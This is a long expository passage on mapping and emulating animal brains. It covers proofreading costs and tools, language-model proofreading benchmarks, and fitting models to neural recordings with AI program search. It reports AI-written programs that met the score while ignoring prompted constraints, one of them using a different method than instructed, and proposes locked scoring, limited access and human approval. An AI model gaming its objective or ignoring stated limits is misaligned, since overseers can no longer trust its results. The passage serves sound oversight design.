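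Even a finished map leaves out many synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FlyWire connectome has 54.5 million synapses between proofread neurons, out of around 130 million in the whole fly brain. Many of the others are presumably on fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. But strong connections in this map largely agree with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so the remaining errors are probably tolerable for strong connections. A modeller who needs the weak ones has less evidence that they are accurate.

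### What proofreading costs

FlyWire's proofreading took an estimated 33 person-years. The consortium had 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, and volunteers from the public helped, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made about three million edits, which is about 22 per neuron. At 2,000 working hours a year, each edit took about 80 seconds on average.

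Mouse neurons need far more correction than fly neurons. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,500 cells from the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex took over a million edits, or roughly 670 per cell. That is about 30 times as many per cell as in the fly.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that manually proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. It puts the cost at $7–21 billion, or $70,000–210,000 per person-year. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, puts proofreading at more than 95% of the project's cost, though the component figures in that paper, which include $800 million for alignment and segmentation, give between 86% and 95%. Payne works for E11 Bio,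 a non-profit developing a way to avoid most of this work, but proofreading would be by far the largest expense on either calculation.

Better tracing software has since greatly lowered the estimate. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report a 4.4% reduction in the errors of PATHFINDER, Google's newest tracing system, and say this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. That implies a total of about 3,600 person-years. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of one person's time, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years. The two figures may well come from the same measurements, so their agreement doesn't confirm either.

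This would be more than 95% below Wellcome's figure, but the work would still take 360 people ten years. The estimate also assumes that a system tested on mouse cortex works as well in the rest of the brain.

### Fixed tools

PATHFINDER divides the images into short pieces of neuron, finds possible ways to join them, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. Its developers report about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier method. To improve the scoring, Januszewski and Rieger trained a generative model on 1,795 axons that people had checked, then used it to produce millions of synthetic ones. Training a version of PATHFINDER with 10% synthetic data gave a 4.4% improvement, mostly from fewer merge errors.

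Here the generative model only helps train the tracing tool, so no invented tissue goes into the map. But a tool that favours typical shapes may wrongly split an unusual neuron. Human experts couldn't tell the synthetic fragments from real ones, but this doesn't show that the synthetic set includes rare shapes. A lab should check PATHFINDER separately on the most unusual hand-traced neurons, especially if it is mapping a diseased or genetically altered brain.

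Other tools look for errors in a finished segmentation. *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* (2017) trained a network to judge whether the boundary between two segments is real. The same network also rates possible cuts through a segment that may wrongly join separate neurons. People made the final choice, and both novices and experts reduced errors faster than with earlier semi-automatic tools. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) corrects merge errors by applying human-written rules to the three-dimensional shapes of neurons.

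Autoproof learns from proofreaders' past decisions. Its network takes the image around a possible join, with the two segments marked, and estimates whether they belong together. Huang and colleagues trained it on 40,000 decisions from the male fly and tested it on another 20,000. In the test set, 20% of the possible joins were correct. Autoproof found 90% of those, and 90% of the joins it proposed were correct.

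So 200 of every 1,000 candidates are real joins. Autoproof proposes 200, of which 180 are real, and people check those 200 instead of all 1,000. They get 90% of the real joins with 20% of the effort, and they add no false ones as long as they catch Autoproof's 20 mistakes. The 20 real joins that Autoproof missed remain as split errors.

Huang and colleagues then let the tool join fragments without a person checking each join. They ran it on about a million orphan fragments that nobody had examined, and had two proofreaders review a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins. They used this sample to choose a threshold with an expected error rate under 3%, and accepted 200,000 joins automatically. This saved about four person-years and raised the share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides by 1.3 percentage points.

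An error rate of 3% would mean 6,000 false joins. Most would do limited harm, because the tool handled only fragments with 10 to 100 synapses. But the 3% depends on one proofreader's judgement, and the proofreaders sometimes disagreed. People chose the threshold for one fly, and the developers do not yet know how well the tool works on another dataset.

### General models as proofreaders

General-purpose models had mixed results in early tests. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) showed language models pictures of segments from three sides, without the original microscope images. When the models had to choose between two possible partners for a segment, or neither, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 83% of the time on fly data and 79% on mouse data. When they had to accept or reject a proposed join, o4-mini rejected many correct ones and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted nearly all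 of them. Most models struggled to recognize merge errors.

ConnectomeBench2, the successor, uses microscope images of sites that expert proofreaders edited in four species, along with similar sites that they left alone. In September 2026, Li and colleagues used it to compare three kinds of model:

- specialist networks, which are small image models trained to answer one question;
- three open general models, which the researchers adapted by training a small set of added weights on a few thousand expert decisions;
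- two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which got either no examples or four.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on real errors and its accuracy on sites without errors. Guessing scores 50%. None of the models had been trained on human or zebrafish tissue.

| Question | Best specialist | Best adapted general model | Claude Opus 5, no examples | Claude Opus 5, four examples |
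|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, split errors | 94.9 | 93.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| Mouse, merge errors | 86.1 | 84.6 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Fly, split errors | 90.1 | 86.6 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Fly, merge errors | 79.7 | 80.1 | 57.0 | 61.9 |
| Human, split errors | 85.4 | 83.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Human, merge errors | 66.9 | 77.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Zebrafish, split errors | 89.3 | 88.0 | not tested | not tested |
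| Zebrafish, merge errors | 74.7 | 82.7 | not tested | not tested |

With four examples, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5 on the fly data, scoring 74.4% on split errors and 67.7% on merge errors, but was still well behind the specialists. Both models saw only one set of images per site and had to answer in a single word, so they couldn't ask for another view or follow the neuron further, as a human proofreader would.

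On familiar species, a specialist model is about as accurate as an adapted general model and costs less per image. On new species, the adapted models scored higher, at least on merge errors, which are the more harmful kind. Li and colleagues suggest that broad training on images and text gives these models context that small networks lack. The evidence for the adapted models' lead is thin, because the benchmark's full test set has only 60 merge-error questions for human tissue and 54 for zebrafish, so a lead of eight or ten points could come from a handful of answers.

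If the advantage is real, a lab working on a new species could start with an adapted general model and switch to a specialist model once its proofreaders have made enough decisions to train one. Using a general model this way doesn't require more autonomy, because a model that outputs yes or no for a single site is a fixed tool, even if the same model could act as an agent elsewhere.

### Agents that find and make edits

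*NeuroRefiner* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the work to language models. One agent checks a whole segmentation for places that seem broken or noisy. Another writes an instruction such as "connect" or "remove", with a location, and a specialist network carries it out. A third accepts the edit or requests a new instruction. The process stops after at most five rounds, and unresolved cases go to people.

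On images of larval zebrafish, the hardest of three datasets, NeuroRefiner's F1 score was about 3% higher than the best earlier one. The F1 score combines how much of the neuron a method finds with how much of what it finds is correct. But these were fluorescence images, in which only a few neurons show up against a dark background. In electron microscope images, neurons are packed together, so a wrong connection is much easier to make.

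The approval step can also miss errors. All three agents run on the same model, so they may share the same blind spots. According to Yan and colleagues, the agent that accepts edits receives the instruction and the segmentation before and after the edit, but not the microscope image. It can check whether an edit made the neuron less fragmented but not whether the tissue supports the connection, so it could accept a neat but false join. NeuroRefiner also has more autonomy than a supervised agent, because people see only the cases on which the agents give up.

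*Probe-EM* leaves the decision to people and presents evidence that this works. A person picks a segment, and the software searches within 500 nanometres of each loose end for pieces that might continue it. It tests each candidate, adds the ones that pass, and repeats the search from their ends. If a new piece has suspiciously many ends, often a sign of a merge, the software stops following that branch.

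On its own, *Probe-EM* made many errors. About 37% of what it added to bundles of axons was wrong, as was about 43% of what it added when it started from a cell body. But when three experienced annotators used its suggestions, their average time per task fell from 38 minutes to 25, and their average F1 score rose from 0.865 to 0.922. Three people are too few to establish how much time another lab would save, but the result suggests that a tool can be useful even when more than a third of its output is wrong, provided that people can easily reject its suggestions.

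An agent might still be useful for cases that need several kinds of evidence, such as an axon that disappears at a run of missing sections and could continue in any of twenty places. The agent could collect views from different angles, run the specialist tools and write up the argument for each candidate, and a person would then choose between them.

### When 95% accuracy isn't enough

The specialists' 95% score on mouse split errors comes from a test in which half the sites contained errors. In a real volume, most candidate sites contain no error. In the training data Jiang and colleagues prepared for the methods they compared with *Probe-EM*, about 1 in 21 pairs of segments belonged together (433 pairs did and 8,699 didn't).

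Suppose that 1 site in 20 is a true split error, and that a checker has 95% sensitivity (it catches 95% of the errors) and 95% specificity (it leaves 95% of the sound sites alone). Out of 2,000 sites:

- 100 are errors, of which the checker corrects 95 and misses 5;
- 1,900 are sound, of which it leaves 1,805 alone and wrongly edits 95.

The AI fixes 95 of the map's 100 errors but introduces 95 new ones, so the map still has 100 errors. The map is also worse overall, because the new errors are false merges, which are worse than the splits it fixed.

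Odds give the same result. Before the check, the odds that a site is an error are 1 to 19. A positive result is 19 times as likely at an error as at a sound site, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the initial odds by 19 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

The problem gets worse as people fix errors, because the remaining errors are rarer. Once only 1 site in 100 is an error, the same checker makes about five wrong edits for every right one. An unchanged tool that worked well early in proofreading may therefore do damage later.

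### A rule for sending cases to people

How sure a tool should be before a lab accepts its edit depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a proposed join is right, M the cost of missing a split, W the cost of a wrong join, and r the cost of having a person look at the site. If people judge the sites correctly, the lab has three options:

1. Accepting the join without a look costs (1 − p) × W on average. This is cheaper than a human check when p is above 1 − r/W.
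2. Leaving the site alone costs p × M. This is cheaper than a human check when p is below r/M.
3. Between those two values, a person should decide.

For example, suppose that a check takes one minute, a missed split wastes ten minutes of the project's time, and a wrong join wastes 50. The lab should then accept proposed joins that are more than 98% likely to be correct, ignore those less than 10% likely, and send the rest to people. These figures are invented, and a real project would have to estimate its own. A wrong join between two large neurons does far more damage than one that attaches a tiny fragment, so the lab should set separate thresholds for the two cases. If a wrong join wasted 1,000 minutes, the lab would need 99.9% certainty to skip the human check.

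The tool's score is often not the p in this rule. If the tool was trained on equal numbers of errors and sound sites, its scores overstate the probability of an error when fewer than half the sites are errors. When the real rate is 1 in 20, the lab has to convert each score to odds and divide by 19. A score of 95% then means a probability of 50%, and a score of 68% means only about 10%. A real probability of 98% requires a score of about 99.9%.

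Networks can also be overconfident, so a lab shouldn't rely on this correction alone. It should also have people judge a few thousand sites with the natural mix of errors, and measure how often the tool is right at each score. It should repeat this for each brain region and as errors become rarer. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they tested Autoproof on the natural mix and reviewed a fresh sample before choosing a threshold.

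A second checker helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If two independent checkers of the kind described above agreed on an error, the probability that the error is real would rise from 50% to 95%. Two copies of one model checking the same image would raise it much less, because they will often be wrong about the same sites. A second kind of evidence is better still, and a lab can add some to the tissue before imaging it.

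### Barcodes in the tissue

Park and colleagues developed PRISM, E11 Bio's method for giving neurons barcodes. They inject a living animal with a mixture of viruses that carry the genes for 18 slightly different proteins. Each neuron takes up a random subset of these genes and fills with the corresponding proteins. After the animal dies, the researchers expand the tissue to five times its size, stain for one group of proteins after another, and record which of the 18 each stretch of neuron contains.

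With 18 proteins that are each present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If every protein had an even chance of entering each neuron, two neurons would share a barcode about once in 262,144 pairs. If each had only a 20% chance, most neurons would contain only a few of the proteins, and about one pair in 1,000 would match. At that rate, a match is still strong evidence when choosing between a few candidates, but it is too weak to identify one neuron among the mouse's 70 million.

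In about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, software that used the barcodes traced neurons eight times as far before making an error as software that used a single fluorescent colour. It also reconnected pieces of neuron across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres. The comparison was with single-colour light microscopy, so it doesn't show that PRISM beats electron microscopy. The results also apply only to neurons that took up the viruses, and the volume was about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

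Barcodes could reduce the autonomy that proofreading needs, because a fixed tool can compare the lists of proteins on the two sides of a gap. Otherwise a person or an AI has to judge from shape and context whether an axon continues across it. Payne expects that some cases will still need people, and wants proofreading software to show them the barcodes.

The lab has to choose this option while the animal is alive, and the choice commits the project to expansion microscopy. The barcodes are built on a green fluorescent protein. A lab that plans to record activity first would have to confirm in other animals that this extra fluorescence doesn't interfere with the recording and that the viruses don't change how the neurons behave.

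### Limits on proofreading tools

Proofreading tools should only propose edits. They need read access to the images and the segmentation, and write access to a list that gives each proposal's location, segments, score and evidence. A separate fixed program that the tools can't change should apply the edits that people have approved. It should also hold back any proposal to join two segments that each contain a cell body, since a neuron has only one, and send it to a person. This check catches some of the worst merges with almost no extra work, but it misses those between loose pieces of axon.

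In a fish project, people can review most proposed edits one by one, but a mouse project would have too many. At 670 edits per cell, 70 million neurons would need about 47 billion edits, which would take 65,000 person-years even at ten seconds each. Newer tracing software leaves fewer errors, but people would still have to approve most edits in batches. They would set the threshold for each type of edit and check a sample of the finished edits afterwards. They should still review every cut and all joins between large segments individually.

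The lab should log every edit so that people can reverse it. Software for this already exists. Brown and colleagues built their benchmark with CAVE, a system that can show a segmentation as it was at any point in its proofreading, and Janelia's DVID keeps similar versions. The log should also record which version of which tool proposed each edit, the edit's score, and who approved it. If a version turns out to be faulty, the lab can find all its edits at once. Undoing them may not be simple, because people may since have attached good branches to a bad join. The software should therefore list the later edits that depend on each one.

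The tools should have no access to results about circuits (activity recordings, lists of which cells connect to which, and the scores of any brain model). Suppose a tool has to decide whether an unclear branch connects two fish neurons. It will be right more often if it can use a recording that shows the two firing together. But when a model built on the map later predicts that they fire together, the prediction isn't a fair test, because the tool used that recording to draw the map.

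This rule gives up some useful evidence. One version of Autoproof compared the partners of two fragments, because pieces of the same neuron should have similar inputs and outputs. Together with information about shape, this improved the results only slightly, and Huang and colleagues left both out when they made the 200,000 automatic joins. Using partner lists also favours connections that look like the ones already in the map, which would make the brain seem more regular than it is. A lab could still use the lists to choose which sites people examine first, if it doesn't use them to decide whether to join the fragments. That decision can still use evidence visible at the site, such as a synapse close to a broken end.

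Human proofreaders can have the same bias. In FlyWire's early phase, laboratories did much of the proofreading on neurons they wanted to study, and they may well have had expectations about where those neurons led. If a later test of the model depends on a connection, a second proofreader who doesn't know the recordings or the hypothesis should check any unclear joins in it.

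## Fitting the model to the data

To turn a wiring map into a working model, software adjusts the unknown connection strengths and response speeds until the model's activity matches the recordings. A lab can redo a bad fit from saved data, and people can define the scoring rule in advance, so a bounded optimizer (level 2) is enough. The main danger is a simulation that predicts the recordings very well but works quite differently from the brain.

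### What the wiring map leaves open

A simple model describes each neuron i by one number, its activity rᵢ, which changes over time according to

τᵢ × drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼrⱼ + bᵢ + sᵢ)

- Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and is negative if j inhibits i.
- bᵢ sets how easily the neuron becomes active.
- τᵢ, the time constant, sets how slowly it responds.
- sᵢ is its input from the senses.
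- f is a curve that keeps activity within limits.

The software has to find W, b and τ, and the map helps most with W. The *ZAPBench* recording by Lueckmann and colleagues covers 71,721 neurons at 7,879 moments, or about 565 million readings. If any neuron could connect to any other, the software would have to find 5.1 billion connection strengths, nine times the number of readings. If a map showed that each neuron had 100 inputs (an invented figure), only about 7 million strengths would remain.

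Even then, the readings contain less information than the same number of independent readings would, because neurons' activity tends to rise and fall together. The readings are also nearly a second apart, which is too long a gap to measure the time constant of a neuron that responds within 20 milliseconds.

### Why many settings fit equally well

Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C is always three times as active as either. If C adds up its inputs, the strengths of its connections from A and B must sum to 3. Strengths of 2 and 1 fit the recording perfectly, but so do 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 5 and −2. A map showing no synapse from B to C leaves only 3 and 0. If both neurons connect to C, finding the strengths requires perturbing A alone.

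Modellers call this problem parameter degeneracy. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated it in 2004 with a three-cell model of a circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions and found that very different synapse strengths and neuron properties could produce almost identical activity. They suggested that healthy animals may differ in the same way, so a value measured in one animal may be wrong for another.

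In a 2025 study of how much a connectome helps, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained a "student" network to copy a "teacher" with the same wiring but different neuron properties. The shared wiring often left the student's activity poorly determined. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was enough to make the two networks agree, and researchers can use the study's theory to help choose which neurons to record.

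Janne Lappalainen and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2024 with the fly's visual system. They took the wiring of 64 cell types from the connectome and adjusted the unknown properties until the network could detect motion, without fitting it to any recordings of neurons. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which is some evidence against the critics who distrust filling gaps by training a model until it performs well. But the researchers knew what the circuit was for, and few parts of a brain have such a clear task.

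### Forecasting a whole fish brain

In *ZAPBench*, a model receives either 4 consecutive measurements of the fish's neurons (about four seconds) or 256 (about four minutes) and has to predict the next 32 (about half a minute). The benchmark splits the recording into nine conditions according to what the fish was seeing. For eight of them, modellers train on 70% of the data, choose between models on 10% and test on the remaining 20%. They use the ninth only for testing.

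The score is the mean absolute error, the average difference between predicted and recorded activity:

error = (1/NT) × Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

The sum runs over N neurons and T test moments, and the benchmark reports it separately for each number of steps ahead.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared several forecasting models with two naive rules. One repeats a neuron's recent average, and the other looks up how the neuron usually responded at the same point in a repeated stimulus. The second rule worked surprisingly well. When models had only four measurements as input, 53 of 120 runs beat it at predicting 32 steps ahead. A program can therefore get a respectable score without representing any influence of one neuron on another.

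Models that combined information across neurons had no clear advantage over models that predicted each neuron from its own past. The exception was a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video and did best overall with four measurements. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because brain activity is partly random.

### Letting software write the model

A forecasting model is a program, so software can also search for a better program. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system for this called ERA. It works in a loop:

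1. People supply a description of the task, the data, a score and usually a starting program.
2. The software picks one of the programs tried so far.
3. A language model receives that program with its score and writes a changed version.
4. The new version trains and runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which scores it on the validation data.
5. The software stores the new version as a branch of the old one and returns to step 2.

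To pick a program to build on, the software adds each program's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, to a bonus that favors programs it has rarely built on. With the setting that worked well in ERA's tests, the bonus is (1/n) × √N / (1 + V). In this formula, n is the number of programs, V is one plus the number of programs descended from the one being scored, and N is the sum of V over all programs.

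Suppose there are 101 programs, N is 400, and the best program already has 18 descendants. Its total is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The sixth-best program has a rank of 0.95, but if it has no descendants, its bonus is 0.10 and its total is 1.05, so the software tries it next. The software can return to any earlier program in this way when the current line stops improving.

A language model writes ERA's code, but ERA is still a bounded optimizer because people set the score and supply the data. On the fish data, its first search produced a program that beat every earlier model, including the video network, except when predicting one step ahead. Aygün and colleagues then ran a separate search for that case, and the resulting program beat the earlier models there too.

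Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, tried the same one-step task with a commercial system designed to need far fewer attempts. The errors in the table come from his article.

| Model | Error one step ahead | Training the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Video network, designed by people | 0.0182 | 36 hours on 16 A100 GPUs |
| ERA | 0.0176 | under 2 hours on one T4 GPU |
| Aster | 0.0182 | up to 3 hours on one T4 GPU |

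Aster reached this error in 34 attempts over about two and a half days. Bicker, whose company sells access to Aster, says it matched the video network with 190 times less compute. This figure seems to compare the video network's 576 GPU-hours with a single three-hour training run. The time limits on all 34 attempts add up to 62 hours, so Aster would have used about a ninth of the GPU-hours, though on a T4, which is a much weaker chip.

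ERA's search was probably longer than Aster's. An attempt on the fish data took 192 minutes on average, and ERA's scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 attempts, so a search of that length would use roughly 960 to 3,200 GPU-hours. A small lab could run Aster's search more easily than ERA's.

These programs forecast well, but they aren't emulations. The fish's connectome wasn't finished, so ERA couldn't use it. ERA's first winning program instead calculated a "global brain state" from all the neurons and used it to help predict each one.

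Aygün and colleagues also had ERA build a more biological version from Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The best program simulated every neuron separately, with no synapses, and continually adjusted each neuron's properties based on its recent activity. A second network then corrected the output to make up for the missing interactions between neurons. It did about as well as the simpler forecasting models but worse than the video network. Someone who saw only the program's Hodgkin–Huxley equations could easily mistake it for a model of the fish's circuits.

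### A simulated fish with known wiring

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used ERA's search method on a simulated fish whose circuit they knew completely. This let them check whether the program had found the fish's mechanisms, which isn't possible with a real fish because nobody knows all of its mechanisms.

The virtual larva has a body, swims in simulated water and turns to follow moving stripes. The recording covers 36 units of its circuit. Eight receive motion signals from the eyes, 24 combine these signals, and four control swimming and turning. The recording contains 400,000 measurements, one millisecond apart, across four patterns of stripe movement. Three patterns provided the data for training, validation and ordinary testing, and the fourth was held out to test how models handled a new stimulus. Each program had to predict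 256 milliseconds of activity from the starting state, the visual input and whether the fish was swimming.

They first tested the true circuit with its visual input removed. Its activity died away, and its predictions were worse than assuming that nothing would change. When they restored the input, the error fell to the computer's rounding limit. A lab that left out an important input could therefore get a poor score for the correct model and reject it.

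Then they ran two searches of up to 500 programs each, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the code. One search had no information about the wiring. For the other, the prompt described the three groups of units and listed which of the eight input units connect to each of the 24 middle ones. The prompt left out how strong the connections are and whether they excite or inhibit. Both searches scored programs only by their error on the three familiar patterns.

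To check the mechanisms, the researchers calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every unit one step later, and compared the result with the true circuit. They also started the model with one unit or all units fully active and tracked how the activity faded. Activity runs from 0 to 1. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Measure | No wiring, best program | No wiring, median of top 50 | Wiring given, best program | Wiring given, median of top 50 |
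|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00833 | 0.00027 | 0.00030 |
| Mismatch with true connections | 8.33 | 7.58 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Error in fading activity, at rest | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Error in fading activity, swimming | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The best program from the search without wiring was almost perfect on familiar stimuli, but its error was 2,800 times larger on the new one. That program was unusually bad; the median error for the top 50 rose about ninetyfold. When the search used the wiring, the median rose between seven- and eightfold, from a lower starting point.

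The best program without wiring made little use of the eight input units. It predicted the 24 middle units from one another's past activity, although these units don't connect to one another in the true circuit. The best program with wiring correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and their relative strengths.

In both searches, the language model's prompt included instructions to capture the causal rules rather than memorize the training data, and a warning that the test would include unfamiliar patterns. But the score didn't reward capturing the rules or handling unfamiliar patterns, and the resulting programs reflected what it did reward.

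Testing on new stimuli helps, but it can't fully replace checking the mechanism. Among the middle half of the top 50 programs without wiring, errors on the new stimulus ranged from 0.006 to 0.023, while mismatch with the true connections ranged only from 7.55 to 7.73. One program could therefore have several times less error on the new stimulus than another and still be about as wrong about the circuit.

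The successful search had more information than a connectome would provide. Its prompt also specified which visual signal drives each input unit and that swimming changes how those units respond. Lueckmann and colleagues didn't test the connection list without these hints, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the list. The simulated recording was also complete and almost a thousand times faster than the real one, and the list had none of the split errors, merge errors and missing synapses that a real map will have.

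The winning program also did not recover the whole mechanism. Within the groups of units, it used small general-purpose networks in place of the true circuit's much simpler equations. It came close to emulating the circuit's connections but only simulated what happens inside each unit.

### A fixed objective

These results suggest an objective with two kinds of error and one firm constraint. It is a proposal, and no lab appears to have adopted it in this form. The optimizer should minimize

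L = R + λP, with Wᵢⱼ = 0 wherever the map shows no connection from j to i

R is the model's error on ordinary recordings, divided by the error of a naive rule such as looking up the usual response. P is its error in predicting how a perturbation changes activity, divided by the error from assuming that the perturbation changes nothing. On both measures, a naive model scores 1, and a perfect model would score 0 if the data had no noise. λ sets how much perturbations count, and the lab should choose it before the search begins.

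For example, suppose model A has R = 0.6 and P = 1.1, while model B has R = 0.7 and P = 0.5. An optimizer that used only the recordings would keep A, even though its predictions are worse than assuming that perturbations have no effect. With λ = 1, A scores 1.7 and B scores 1.2, so the optimizer keeps B.

The wiring should be a firm constraint rather than a penalty, because an optimizer can accept a penalty in exchange for accuracy. If each invented connection adds a penalty of 0.01 but reduces prediction error by 0.02, the optimizer will keep adding them.

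The validation data for R should include a kind of stimulus that is absent from the training data, and the lab should keep another kind for the final test. For P, the lab should average repeated trials before comparing them with the model, so that random variation doesn't hide the effect of the perturbation.

P is hard to apply in practice to the *ZAPBench* fish, because its nine conditions vary what the fish sees and include no perturbations. The lab would have to perturb other larvae and match their neurons to the model by cell type. If animals differ as much as Prinz and colleagues suggested, this would be a weaker test than perturbing the same fish. This difficulty is a good reason to include perturbations in the next recording that a lab plans to pair with a connectome.

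Even a good value of L won't remove all the degeneracy. The lab should run the optimizer many times from different starting values and keep all the models that score about equally well. If a connection's strength ranges from 0.2 to 5 across these models, the data haven't determined it. The lab should report that range and try to choose later perturbations that narrow it.

### What the search may change

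| Part of the model | The search may change | People lock |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | strengths, within a set range | which neurons connect, and whether they excite or inhibit where this is known |
| Neuron properties | thresholds and time constants, within plausible ranges | the list of properties, and which neurons share values |
| Equations | the form of a neuron's update rule, up to a size limit | what information the rule receives |
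| Sensory input | nothing | which neurons receive it, and when |
| Scoring | nothing | the formula, λ, the data split and the scoring program |

Stating these limits in a prompt isn't enough. When Aygün and colleagues used ERA on gene-activity data, experts checked 30 programs it had been told to write using a particular method, and found that two used a different one. A program that similarly broke a wiring rule could score better for it, and the search would then build on that program.

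In a safer design, the search writes only the rule for updating a single neuron. A locked program then runs that rule across the brain, giving it only the neuron's own state, its sensory input and the activity of the neurons that connect to it. ERA's "global brain state" would be impossible, because the rule would never receive the state of the whole brain. The lab can check the result as in the simulated fish, by changing one neuron's activity slightly and confirming that only the neurons it connects to respond at the next step.

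The size limit matters because a large enough network inside each neuron could imitate many mechanisms that the real neuron lacks. Making all neurons of one type share a rule also helps, since the rule then has to work for many cells at once.

People may still need to revise the objective. Aygün and colleagues point out that devising a score for a new scientific problem takes expertise and several attempts. The lab can change the objective between searches as long as it records the reason and rescores the earlier models with the new formula. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a later model scored higher because it is better or because the new formula is more lenient.

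### Proposals for new mechanisms

There is a good case for letting agents propose mechanisms freely. A fixed list of equations can't include a process that nobody has thought of, and a strict wiring constraint excludes some known processes, such as signaling by chemicals that worm neurons release outside their synapses. If the model omits a signal that matters, the optimizer will distort the synapse strengths to compensate. ERA's best program for gene data combined two existing methods without being told to, which suggests that a search can find useful ideas its users didn't supply.

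In the simulated fish, the programs that had the wiring predicted better even on familiar stimuli, but there the wiring constraint was correct. In a real brain, a model less constrained by the wiring map may predict better because it includes something the map lacks, or because it has more ways to fit the data. The score alone doesn't show which, so a better score shouldn't be enough to accept a new mechanism.

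Language models can already suggest what parts of a circuit do. *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* (Yin and Cardona, 2026) describes LLantia, a system for the fly brain, which has about 9,000 cell types. LLantia collected published findings on 411 of them. For each cell type, software then gave a language model the type's connections and the known functions of related cells, and the model proposed what the type does.

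To test this, the researchers used 488 cell types with known functions, some from experts' lists, and hid each type's function when the model had to propose it. The proposals resembled the published description of the same type more than those of other types. They became noticeably worse when the researchers removed the findings on other cells, but changed much less when the researchers only disguised the cell names. This suggests that the model was using the evidence supplied and not just remembering papers.

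One of LLantia's proposals also agreed with an experiment published after the language model's release. The proposal was that a visual cell type responds mainly when other senses are quiet, and that another cell type is one source of the inhibition. The experiment found that the visual cells became more active after researchers removed the fly's antennae, and it implicated the same source. This is a single case, and a proposal can resemble the published description but get the mechanism wrong. LLantia's proposals can help researchers decide what to test, but they don't supply the strengths or time constants that a model needs.

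A supervised agent (level 3) could take proposals further by writing them as equations, as long as it works on a separate copy of the model. A lab could handle each proposal in four steps:

1. The agent names the biological process, the cells involved and the parameters it would add. It also describes an experiment for which the new model and the current one predict different results.
2. A fixed program fits the new model under the usual objective. It also fits several controls with the same number of extra parameters attached to randomly chosen cells. If the controls improve as much, the benefit probably came from having more parameters.
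3. Experimenters check the prediction against perturbation trials that they set aside for this purpose, or perturb new larvae if none of those trials is suitable.
4. A named person who isn't responsible for the model's score decides whether to add the process to the approved list. The lab then refits the competing models with the same option available.

For example, the model might predict a fish's activity badly for several minutes after every sudden flash. An agent could propose that certain cells release a slow-acting chemical. If so, silencing those cells during the flash should shorten the flash's effect on activity, whereas a model without the chemical might predict no change. A general correction term could also remove the error from the score, but it wouldn't identify which cells to silence.

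This route is slow, and some correct proposals will fail because no available experiment can test them. The lab can keep proposals it can't test in a separate version of the model, labelled as unconfirmed, and use that version for forecasting. It shouldn't count that version's extra accuracy as evidence that it has emulated the fish.

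## Testing the emulation independently of the AI that built it

A search that tries a thousand programs ends with the one that scored best, and part of that score may come from luck or a shortcut. Somebody then has to check whether the model works like the animal, using measurements and methods that the search couldn't influence. A fixed tool (level 1) can run the comparison, since it only feeds the model recorded inputs and measures how far its output is from the animal's. People should choose what to compare. AI can look for weaknesses in the model, but it shouldn't decide whether the model passes.

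### What a test has to show

Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of three challenges across the field. They want emulations to be tested on how they respond to controlled perturbations and how they behave in a body, as well as on how well they predict activity. Each test can catch faults that the others miss.

Predicting held-out activity is the easiest test to run and the easiest to pass without the right mechanism, as the forecasting programs for the zebrafish did. It also needs a realistic standard, because an animal never responds in exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that testers accept errors smaller than the variation between repeated trials, which is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose each trial is the animal's average response plus noise with variance s². The average squared difference between two trials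 is 2s², but a perfect prediction of the average response would have an average squared error of only s². A model with an average squared error just under 2s² would therefore pass, even though its systematic error is almost as large as the noise.

Perturbations test whether the model has the right causal relationships. The test perturbations should differ in kind from those used to fit the model. For example, if the lab fitted the model using pulses that excite small groups of cells, the test could silence cells instead.

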